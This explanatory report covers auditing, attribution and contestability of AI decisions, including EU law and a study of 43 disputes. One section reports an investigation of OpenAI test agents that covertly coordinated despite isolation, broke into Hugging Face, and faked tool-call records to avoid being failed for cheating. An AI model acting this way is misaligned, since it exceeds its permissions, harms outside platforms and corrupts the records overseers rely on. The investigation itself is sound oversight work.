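They sorted the components by how much an outsider could inspect. For some, both the logic and the numbers are visible, as with the formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100. For others, the logic is visible but the numbers in use may differ. For example, the code reduces the weight of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a factor of 0.75, but X can override that value without anyone outside seeing it. Some components appear only as requests to another system, including the one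 that attaches notes to posts using Grok, X's language model. The least inspectable appear only as names, such as a table of "evergreen" content that the code mentions but never describes.

Tracing stopped at 13 points, where the live system depended on a model, service, list or setting that was not in the release. The components that filter and rank posts, which matter most to users, were mainly in the two least inspectable groups, and adding Grok in 2025 made this worse. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in old code that the 2025 system no longer uses. An auditor who didn't check which code was live would have reported these as further gaps.

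X's own engineers can presumably see what is behind most of these dead ends, and European regulators can require large platforms to explain how their recommender systems work. The audit therefore shows what outsiders can trace from the public release, not what a regulator could trace by requiring an explanation. Even a complete release would describe only how the system works in general. Explaining why a user saw a particular post at a particular time would also require a record of the inputs and settings at that moment. Likewise, Dana would still need entry 88,412 even if the supplier published all the code for the council's agent.

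### Reconstructing what 1,200 AI agents did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then allowed three outside investigators to spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and methods.

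OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. The investigators had a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and none gave the time of each action.

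They matched messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them. They estimated the missing times and tested the estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but gaps in the transcripts reduced the share they could see to a bit over 90%.

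These figures describe the final collection. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this method, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. This led the investigators to revise their report significantly. OpenAI was cooperative, but it was still the organisation under investigation and had to choose which records to hand over.

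The agents were hard to identify because they had named themselves. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it referred to an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. A log of those 9 agents' actions would be incomplete without a record of where their instructions came from.

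About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that printed SPOOFTEST when it should have printed REAL. METR could not rule out larger or subtler fakes. The agents had a motive, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.

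A hash chain would not have caught these fakes, because the entries were already false when the system wrote them. A separate record that the agent cannot access would be better. In Dana's case, the payment system could log every order it receives, and an investigator could compare the two logs.

The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

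Still, they established within a few days who did what among more than a thousand agents, which suggests that large numbers alone do not prevent traceability. They needed a cooperative company, specialists and a great deal of computing. Someone appealing against a benefits decision is unlikely to have any of these, and will depend much more on clear records kept from the start.

### From an AI agent to its principal

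OpenAI ran all of those agents, so tracing them to a principal was easy. But an agent that places an order on a website may carry no sign of who sent it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this the "legal attribution gap". The protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorised it to act. Blycha and colleagues also think that people in most organisations now use agents without the organisation's approval, in which case even the principal may be unaware of them.

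A name alone would not fix this, because anyone can copy it. A more useful identifier includes a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its messages with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. A valid signature on an order shows that the order came from something that had the private key, but not who owns the agent, so somebody also has to keep a register connecting each key to a person or company. Blycha and colleagues propose a register in which every AI system has an entry tied to at least one identified legal person.

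He and colleagues distinguish four conceptions of what makes AI agents accountable. Suppose an agent takes a tenant's deposit for a flat that does not exist. The transparency conception relies on somebody watching what agents do, which here might produce a detailed record of the fraud without identifying who was behind it. The reputation conception relies on public identities with track records, so a bad rating might warn the next tenant. The prevention conception relies on blocking harmful actions, which helps this tenant only if it stops the fraud. The attribution conception requires a reliable way to trace the harmful action to a specific legal person, available only through due process, so that the tenant has somebody to sue.

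He and colleagues argue that only attribution carries legal force, at least for acts with legal consequences such as fraud, injury or breach of contract. They regard the other three as useful additions. This seems mostly right, though a compensation fund could repay the tenant without anyone identifying the swindler. Attribution is also not enough on its own. Dana knew from the day her letter arrived that the council was responsible for paying her, but she still needed the log to find out what had gone wrong.

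### How finely to sign

Somebody also has to decide how often an agent signs. He and colleagues call the set of actions that leave a verified record the "accountability surface". An agent might sign nothing, identify itself once when it connects to a service, sign every call (each separate request), or sign every message within a call.

Suppose the council's agent connected to the payment system at midnight on 3 March and stopped 300 payments before morning. If the agent had identified itself only when it connected, the record would show only that it was connected that night. A signature on every call would link the agent to the specific order that stopped Dana's benefit. Signing every message would also cover the other messages the two systems exchanged.

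Signing more often gives better evidence, but it also lets a service build a more detailed history of the agent, and so perhaps of its owner. In the scheme proposed by He and colleagues, an agent signs every call, but only to services that require signatures, so cancelling its credential takes effect the next time it calls one of them. But an agent can create helpers that share its key, and a signature then cannot show which of them acted. Harm that an agent does outside the signed calls has to be traced with ordinary evidence.

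### China's divided identity link

A paper by He and colleagues discusses signing as part of its description of a national identity system for AI agents in China. Many commercial systems register each agent to a verified owner whose identity the system's operator can see. The Chinese system divides the identifying information between two government bodies, which is meant to keep owners traceable while hiding their identities from every business the agent deals with.

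A person first proves their identity, partly through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency. The person then registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential confirming that a verified person stands behind the agent. The ministry has no record of the agent, so tracing an agent to a name requires the Center to match the agent to the number and the ministry to match the number to the name. Websites the agent visits receive the credential, which contains neither the name nor the number.

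To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the number and then orders the ministry to say whose it is. Someone who broke into only one of the two databases would get half of the information needed to trace the agent.

The main objection is that both halves belong to the same state. No technical barrier stops an authority with power over both bodies from combining the halves. Policy and law require a valid legal order, but the software would not block an improper one. Nobody tells the person when a trace happens. Each body can log its own step, but no outside body can currently combine the two logs to check a complete trace. The Center can also group all of one person's agents into a single unnamed profile and disable them together at an authorised agency's request.

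He and colleagues make most of these criticisms themselves. They also have an interest in the system, since He runs a company that helped to develop it and owns shares in the venture that operates it, and the other authors work for public bodies connected with it. They answer the criticisms by saying that registration is voluntary under present law, and that the design is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authorities doing the tracing. They decline to say whether this is true of China, which is the most important question for anyone whose main worry is the state.

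They discuss two alternatives. A cryptographic threshold scheme would divide the power to trace among several parties, so that tracing would require, for instance, any three of five to take part. They concede that this scheme would resist abuse better, but they expect that the state would appoint the parties anyway. In the European Union's approach, people hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. This protects them better from the state, but a swindler could choose to reveal nothing.

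The system may not be in use yet. In July 2026, He and colleagues said that it was built and that they planned a public launch between July and September. Searches in English and Chinese found no report of a launch by early December, though it could have opened quietly. Other Chinese schemes are further along and easy to confuse with it. In June, Cao (2026) reported on national standards that include identity codes for agents, in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. Officials had issued more than 2,000 codes by late July, according to 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has also opened an identity network for agents to the public, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. Both appear to be separate from the divided system.

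### Straw principals and surveillance

A trace can work as designed and still reach the wrong person. A swindler might steal someone's identity, or use payment or threats to get someone else to register agents. The person who registers is what He and colleagues call a "straw principal". They expect the problem to arise in China because other real-name systems have produced markets in verified accounts. Their own design makes it easier, since a person who passes the face check once can then register any number of agents. The trace would give a court a real person's name, but investigators would have to find the swindler by other means, perhaps by tracing payments.

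An organisation can produce much the same result without breaking any rules. If the council had named a junior official as the person responsible for its agent, the act would be traced to someone who could not have refused the waiver or changed the search.

Hiding owners from businesses also weakens the other kinds of accountability. A website that bans one dishonest agent may soon be dealing with another from the same owner, and bad reviews of the old agent will not carry over to the new one. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their partial remedy is to let the Center disable all of an owner's agents at once. This also gives the state more power over people who have done nothing wrong.

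Records of AI agents are often also records of people. Under the Chinese design, each service that requires a credential keeps a history of which agents called it and when, and courts can order the service to hand over that history. Services could combine their histories to follow an agent from one service to the next. If an agent books one family's medical appointments, its activity will identify the family no matter who holds the register.

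Entry 88,412 raises a smaller version of this problem, because it includes part of a stranger's payroll record. The appeal body needs to see the two tax numbers to know that they differ. Dana only needs to know that they differ, so the council could show her a version with most of the stranger's details removed. Leaving those details out of the log would have protected the stranger's privacy, but also removed the proof that the agent had confused the stranger with Dana.

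Someone harmed by an anonymous agent under the Chinese system cannot look up the agent's owner and has to persuade a legal authority to begin a trace. In defense of this rule, He and colleagues argue that any way for victims to identify owners would also be open to the businesses the system is meant to keep out. The drawback is that a victim with a signed record of the fraud can do nothing with it if no authority will take up the case.

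## Contestability: what a person needs in order to challenge a decision

Entry 88,412 shows that file B belonged to somebody else. To get her payments restarted, Dana has to present this evidence to someone who can change the decision. Contestability researchers disagree about what a challenge involves, and under at least one definition Dana would not take part in it.

### Who challenges, and when

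In 2017 Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on software for mental health services, described contestability as humans challenging a machine's predictions. They mainly meant the professionals in charge of a system, who could step in before a prediction took effect. At the council, the equivalent would have been an official comparing the two files before the money stopped, the check that the head of benefits waived on 20 February. That check could have spared Dana the whole affair, but it would not have given her a way to object.

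In 2020, the legal scholar Sarra argued for a more demanding standard, under which contesting a decision means arguing against its substance. Dana would then need to know both how the council reached the decision and why it thinks the decision was right, and somebody would have to reply to her. Sarra calls this a procedural relationship, and an official who checks matches but never hears from claimants does not provide one.

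Alfrink and colleagues kept the procedural relationship but wanted systems to be open to dispute at every stage, starting with design. Under their definition, a tenants' group could have objected in January to a search that used only names and birthdays. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, think this definition covers too much. Whether the council should use the agent at all affects every claimant, and experts can answer that question from the agent's track record. But Dana is the one who has to find the mistake if the agent was wrong in her case. They therefore define contestability as giving her information she can use as grounds for demanding that the council revoke the decision.

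Henin and Le Métayer (2021) built their account around norms. Dana would appeal to a rule the council already accepts, such as one that ends the benefit only for claimants who start full-time work, and show that the decision broke it. She would not have to persuade the council that its rules are bad. But few councils could supply either of the inputs needed by the software Henin and Le Métayer designed for this. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that it requires a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of how strong different arguments are.

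These definitions seem to describe different kinds of challenge more than they offer competing accounts of one kind. Dana's appeal is the kind of challenge Sarra had in mind, and Dana makes it on the grounds that Henin and Le Métayer describe.

### Contesting a decision or working around it

Much of the technical research that sounds relevant to Dana is about recourse, which means accepting a decision and working out what the person could change to get a different one next time. Someone refused a loan because of their debts might pay some off, which would make them a safer borrower and change the bank's answer. Dana never had the job, so advice to cut her working hours and reapply would be useless to her.

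Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes the two sides are cooperating, whereas an organisation facing a challenge may prefer that the person never finds the error. Recourse and contestation also require different information. Recourse research tries to screen out advice to be younger or of another race because nobody can act on it, but a person contesting a decision may need to know that their age or race affected it.

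Even a full explanation would not justify the decision. One of the 14 experts on AI regulation and design interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* remarked that describing how a system works does not show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, to mean the case for using the system on anyone. Dana could win her appeal without the council ever making that case, and her neighbour would still face the same agent. The experts thought that collective challenges, such as class actions, were better suited to faulty patterns of decisions, but had not been explored enough in EU law. They also doubted that explanations or individual challenges would help much against a system whose purpose was to penalise people.

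### The minimum steps

Dana learned of the decision, received reasons for it and had the right to object. An independent reviewer with the power to reverse the outcome then looked at the case again. Removing these steps one at a time shows why she needed each of them.

Without notice, Dana would have known only that the money had not arrived. She might have spent two weeks blaming her bank, and the appeal deadline could have passed before she knew there was a decision to appeal.

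If the letter had given no reasons, Dana could still have appealed. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that an applicant can object to being refused a loan whatever the reason was. But she would have had to guess what evidence to send, and might have sent her tenancy agreement when the council needed to see her tax number. General information about the system would not have helped much. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, give the example of ADELE, a pilot system that predicts the outcome of cases for Italian and Bulgarian judges but cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction. The equivalent for Dana would be a leaflet saying that the council compares claims with payroll records, when she needs to know that a record matched and what was in it.

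Standing is easy to forget because people usually have it. Suppose only people currently receiving housing benefit could appeal. When Dana's benefit stopped on 3 March, she would have lost the right to appeal that decision. An auditor might still have found the mistake if the auditor's sample included her.

Suppose the council answers her appeal by running the agent again, and the agent searches by name and date of birth, finds file B and confirms the decision. A human reviewer looking at the same screen might do no better, and the head of benefits would be reviewing the consequences of their own waiver. The review therefore has to be independent, which means that the reviewer is not defending their own decision and can consider evidence that the first decision ignored.

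Finally, a reviewer's agreement won't help Dana unless the reviewer can get her payments restarted. An ombudsman without formal powers might do this, but only if the council follows the ombudsman's recommendation.

This list leaves out speed because a person can still challenge a decision through a slow appeal. But Dana lost her flat even though she had all five steps. A rule that payments continue until the appeal ends would probably have helped her more than a better explanation.

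### What a counterfactual explanation proves

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome: "Had your income been lower, you would have been paid." Software can easily generate one without examining the model's internals, and most people can understand it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularised the method in 2017, suggested that it could help people contest a decision as well as plan for the next one. Two papers from 2026 argue that it helps much less than they suggested.

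The usual approach is to look for the smallest change that would have led to a different result. Because the council's agent matched records by name and date of birth, Dana's letter might read: "Had you been born one day later, you would have been paid." Freiesleben and colleagues have an argument about such explanations that would apply to her as follows:

1. The agent stopped Dana's benefit, but it would have kept paying someone identical to her who was born a day later.
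2. A day's difference in age has no bearing on housing benefit, so both should get the same decision.
3. They get different decisions, so at least one of the decisions is wrong.
4. It could be either. If Dana really had started full-time work, stopping her benefit was right, and the mistake would be to keep paying her imaginary twin.
5. The explanation therefore does not show that the decision about Dana was wrong.

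It shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases, and most models make some errors. The second premise can also fail. A lender may reasonably accept an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally take on the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other popular methods. One, LIME, estimates which facts push a model's score up or down. If LIME indicates that asking for a bigger loan improves an applicant's chances, the model's scores are probably wrong for some similar applicants, but its yes-or-no decisions might all be right.

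The argument is valid, but it concerns what would be enough to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote set a lower standard, under which evidence has to show only a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. The birthday explanation would easily meet that standard. Nobody at the council could say why a birthday should matter, and anyone who tried to find out would soon discover how the search worked.

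Even by this lower standard, the value of a counterfactual depends on what went wrong. It is most useful for challenging discrimination, a ground that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. "Had you been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own. Other cases require more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. If he were told "Had you scored better on the test, you would have been offered an interview," he would still have to show that his condition lowered his score and had little to do with the job.

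Counterfactual explanations are less useful for challenging a decision when a generally accurate model fails to fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He is told that his rating would be lower if he ate meat. The model may have picked up a real pattern, since vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, and his problem is too much iron. He can use the explanation to challenge the prediction only if he knows how diet, iron and his condition are related.

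Whether a counterfactual explanation reveals an error in the data is largely a matter of luck. If the council had told Dana, "Had you not started full-time work, you would have been paid," she would have known at once that it had the wrong information. But it could just as truthfully have said, "Had you been of pension age, you would have been paid," since a different date of birth would have prevented the match, and she would not have learned of the error.

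The organisation usually chooses which of these explanations to send, and can pick one that reveals nothing useful. Sending all of them is impractical. An employer's model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were both. To rule out discrimination on *n* yes-or-no characteristics, someone would have to check 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

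Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own questions, with help from a caseworker who knows what to ask. They would limit the number of questions because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Caseworkers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much of this cost is acceptable. For data errors, they recommend the much simpler step of showing people their records and asking whether they are correct, which could have let Dana spot the wrong tax number in a minute.

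### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by an organisation's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. One is wrong information about the person, such as public records that belong to someone else with the same name. If the council trusts its agent to decide correctly when the facts are correct, and the agent would have paid Dana on the correct facts, then the council is committed to paying her. To prove what the agent would have done, Dana needs to be able to rerun it with the corrected information.

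Another kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so the same process could have produced many others of similar accuracy. If 70 out of 100 such models would stop a person's benefit and 30 would continue it, then either 30 or 70 of them are wrong. For a model picked at random,

chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that would stop it, share that would continue it)

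which here means at least 30%. That is a good reason to look again, though hardly enough on its own to reverse the decision, because the 70 may well be right. It would not have helped Dana at all. The calculation assumes that the data is correct, and 100 models given file B might unanimously have stopped her benefit.

The remaining kind is relevant evidence that the system never considered. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce dated drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues show that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the models make the best possible use of their information. In practice, the student has to explain why the drafts matter, and somebody has to spend time reading them.

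### Software that can receive an objection

Leofante and colleagues want AI systems themselves to take part in this kind of exchange. Most systems produce a result and perhaps one explanation, and the person has no way to reply. A contestable system would also need to assess the person's grounds for objecting and revise its decision process if the objection succeeded.

In one example, a bank lends only to applicants who are continuously employed, which it defines as having a job and having taken no career breaks. An applicant who has taken a break can contest the refusal itself, perhaps with evidence that the employer encouraged the break for training. Someone who took parental leave can contest the reasoning, because it counts the leave against them. A regulator can contest the whole set of rules without mentioning any applicant. The bank might respond by adding exceptions for training and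 parental leave.

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that could support this. It represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and calculates which survive. In a simple version, an argument survives if everything that attacks it fails, and it fails if a surviving argument attacks it. Dana's dispute might look like this:

- **A, the council:** Stop the benefit, because a payroll record shows that Dana has started full-time work.
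- **B, Dana, against A:** The record has a different tax number, so it belongs to someone else.
- **C, the council, against B:** Employers sometimes mistype tax numbers.
- **D, Dana, against C:** The employer has checked, and the number is correct.

Nothing attacks D, so it survives and C fails. B then has no surviving attacker, so it survives and A fails. The system would restore the benefit, and could revise its search to compare tax numbers in future. If Dana had not obtained D, C would have survived and the benefit would have stayed stopped.

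A language model can already read an objection in ordinary language and change its answer, but it might accept a bad objection or reject a good one without anyone knowing why. If the arguments were laid out, an appeal body could see which one determined the decision.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as an attack. For example, mistyped numbers may be so rare that C should never have counted against B. If the council makes that judgment, the system does not provide an independent review, however carefully it calculates. And if a trained model makes the decisions, the arguments have to reflect how it makes them, or Dana will be refuting claims that played no part in her case. Leofante and colleagues concede that, as of 2024, researchers had worked on the separate pieces, and that combining them into a complete system would take considerable engineering.

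### Rights to explanation and challenge in EU law

If Dana's council is in the European Union, her main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law.

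Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, Article 22(3) guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest the decision. A council would more likely rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must contain its own suitable safeguards, so Dana's exact rights might depend on her country's legislation. Article 22(3) also requires intervention only "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the data, so it does not guarantee an independent review.

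For Article 22 to apply, the decision must also be based "solely" on automated processing. Dana's case meets this condition because the agent stopped her benefit without any human approval. If an official had clicked "approve", the council could have argued that a person made the decision, so the waiver that harmed Dana may also have strengthened her legal position. The EU Court of Justice limited this argument on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score on which a lender relies heavily.

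On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them works. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the Court described the main purpose of this right as enabling people to contest decisions. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. An organisation could perhaps satisfy the Court with this kind of counterfactual explanation while giving the person little basis for contesting the decision.

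The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal in March 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, that appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks with the European Parliament had not begun by late November (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026), so the existing text remains in force.

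Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people who are significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions to grant or withdraw public benefits, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

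Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments postponing parts of the Act came into force in July, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reported. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for certain obligations for listed uses like the council's. According to Digital Policy Alert, the amendments also set a fixed date for the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. The effect on Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter from those obligations, but it covers only high-risk systems, so if the rules on what counts as high-risk start later, it may have nothing to apply to until then. Even when it applies, it will entitle Dana only to an explanation, and she will need the GDPR or national law to challenge the decision.

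## What happens when people challenge AI decisions

Dana can have a legal right to challenge a decision without knowing how the council will react if she uses it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, by Yulu Pi and colleagues, examines how organisations reacted in 43 disputes over AI systems. Most resisted at first. Some gave in within days, and one dispute over disability benefits has lasted 14 years.

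### How the researchers chose 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results. They added cases from the news and from two earlier studies, which covered harmful AI incidents and decisions to abandon algorithms. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and left out manifestos, academic criticism and general complaints online. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer showed anything new, ending with 43. One researcher classified all 43, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first researcher about 12 cases, mostly because the first had missed some evidence.

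This method is useful for finding out what kinds of things happen, but poorly suited to measuring how often they do. Someone who appeals quietly, loses and gives up would never appear in the collection. Systems that organisations abandoned are probably overrepresented, since one of the sources was partly about them. The totals below are sums of the study's classifications, not the odds that a challenge will succeed.

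Public-interest groups took part in 31 of the disputes, people affected by a system in 26, and unions, professional bodies or groups of employees in 14. Regulators took part in 12, and the study counts them as challengers because they often could not simply order a company to comply. For example, several European regulators fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, a total of €95.7 million, and it has avoided paying most of this by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

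Affected people acted without any of these allies in only two disputes. The one against Air Canada succeeded. In the other, a customer accused McDonald's of recording drive-through customers' voiceprints without consent, and the case was dismissed. Dana would also be on her own unless an advice centre or a tenants' group took up her case.

### Six ways to resist a challenge

Pi and colleagues sort the organisations' responses into six groups. Many organisations used more than one.

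| Response | Disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the algorithm | 20 | Arkansas officials called a tool that cut people's home-care hours "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Avoiding scrutiny | 16 | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting care budgets was a trade secret |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said that only its clients made hiring decisions |
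| Denying or playing down harm | 15 | An executive at an American eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting who can challenge, or where | 9 | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | At least 5 | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and carried on monitoring them |

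These responses can be honest. A supplier may have had no say in how its customer used a product, and an algorithm may be better than the people it replaced. A successful challenge also does not always correct a mistake. New Zealand's health service prioritised patients for surgery using a score that included ethnicity among other factors. A review found the score ethically justifiable, but the service dropped it after a political backlash.

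Dana could get several of these responses at once. The supplier might point out that the council waived the check on matched records. The council could blame the supplier's search and refuse to release its details because they belong to the supplier.

### Who got what

Some of the 43 disputes had more than one outcome. Organisations abandoned the system, or the disputed part of it, in 16 disputes and repaired it in 5. In 15 there was a wider change, such as a new law or policy. Affected people got compensation, or got back what they had lost, in 7, though this may be 6 because the study's summary of a case about unpaid wages at McDonald's describes it as still in progress. Six disputes produced nothing or only a gesture, and 16 were at least partly unresolved.

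So an organisation was more than twice as likely to drop a system as to make things right with the people it had affected, partly because some challengers, such as Google employees who objected to a military contract, never asked for compensation. But an organisation can also provide one kind of remedy without the other. Character.AI, whose chatbots several families blame for harm to their children, restricted under-18s' access before any of the families' lawsuits had ended. Arkansas did roughly the reverse at one stage, restoring lost benefits while resisting an audit of its tool. The council could likewise pay Dana her 3,600 and leave the search unchanged.

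### A win, a block and a stalled victory

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. Moffatt overpaid, and the airline refused the adjustment the chatbot had promised. In 2023 Moffatt complained to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own actions. If the tribunal had accepted this, Moffatt would have had a claim against software that had no money to pay it. In 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation, and the airline then admitted the error and updated the chatbot.

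Moffatt had lost a known sum because of a specific promise, and the tribunal could order the company to pay. Consumer groups had neither advantage when they challenged facial recognition on São Paulo's metro in 2022. They were mainly trying to prevent future harm. A judge suspended the system, but in October another court overturned the suspension because Brazil's data protection law exempts public security. The authorities also argued that scrapping the system would cost more than keeping it. Pi and colleagues list the case as still on appeal.

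The Idaho dispute is the closest to Dana's. In 2012 people who received care through Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, sued the state over the formula that set their budgets. The state said the formula was a trade secret. The claimants then argued that, whatever the formula was, the state had denied them any real chance to contest the cuts. This argument succeeded, and in 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula and improve appeals, but it missed the deadline. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt and appointed an official to supervise it, and the work was still unfinished in 2026.

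### What seems to help a challenge succeed

Pi and colleagues identify five influences on these outcomes. A challenge does better when the harm is concrete and traceable to someone, when the challengers have allies and publicity, and when the organisation can meet their demand cheaply. Somebody must also be able to enforce the result. The fifth influence is how challengers present the problem. The Idaho claimants, for example, made progress when they switched from arguing about the formula to arguing about fair procedure.

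How easily an institution can back down may affect the outcome of a challenge more than one would expect. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which British universities use to choose students. The prime minister called the system "robust", but the government abandoned it within days. It could use the grades it already had from teachers. Stanford's hospital also had an alternative when an algorithm left most of its junior doctors out of the first round of Covid vaccinations. The hospital apologised and went back to having people decide.

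Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Authors who sued the AI company Anthropic over pirated books and Europeans who complained about Clearview AI both had good evidence and organised support. But only the authors were in a court that could make the company pay, and Anthropic settled for at least $1.5 billion.

The researchers derived these influences from the same 43 cases they use to illustrate them, so the influences are best treated as plausible explanations. Nobody can rerun the A-level dispute, for example, without the teachers' grades to see whether the outcome would change.

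### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Well-known disputes are a tiny share of all challenges. Most are more like Dana's, and an organisation might report only how many appeals it received and how many succeeded. Readers may mistake the success rate for a measure of how often the original decisions were wrong.

Suppose a council refuses 100 claims. Ten people appeal, and eight of them win. The reversal rate is 80%, but nobody has reviewed the other 90 refusals. If the appeal body was right every time, the council made between 8 and 98 mistakes. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make errors rarer among the other 90, but some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't understand the refusal letter.

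A council with a lower reversal rate can even make more mistakes. These numbers are invented too, and again assume that every appeal reached the right result:

| | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals reversed | 8 | 2 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong refusals among the 90 without an appeal | 2 | 38 |
| Wrong refusals in total | 10 | 40 |

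Someone comparing reversal rates would conclude that Council B was more accurate, although it made four times as many mistakes. To estimate the number of mistakes, an independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If 6 out of 30 were wrong, the best estimate would be 18 out of 90, though with a wide margin of error. Wrongly approved claims would need a separate sample, since people rarely appeal when their claims are approved.

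### Whether a human reviewer corrects anything

A low reversal rate may also mean that reviewers agree with whatever the AI system recommended. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. A council could test for it by mixing files with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work.

If the agent's recommendation is wrong in 50 files and right in another 50, a reviewer who reverses 45 of the wrong recommendations and 3 of the right ones is catching errors. If a reviewer instead reverses 5 of each, the reversals have nothing to do with whether the agent was right, though the 10% reversal rate might look like healthy independence in an annual report.

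The distinction matters because organisations use human involvement as a defence. UnitedHealth, an American insurer, is being sued over an algorithm that allegedly led it to refuse care wrongly. It says the tool only advises its staff. That defence would be much stronger if staff often departed from the advice. In September 2025 a judge rejected the insurer's attempt to limit the evidence it must hand over.

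In Detroit, a false facial recognition match led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the technology. Even if he was right about the officers, human checking failed to correct the match. Pi and colleagues connect such cases with the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which frontline staff take the blame for systems they barely control.

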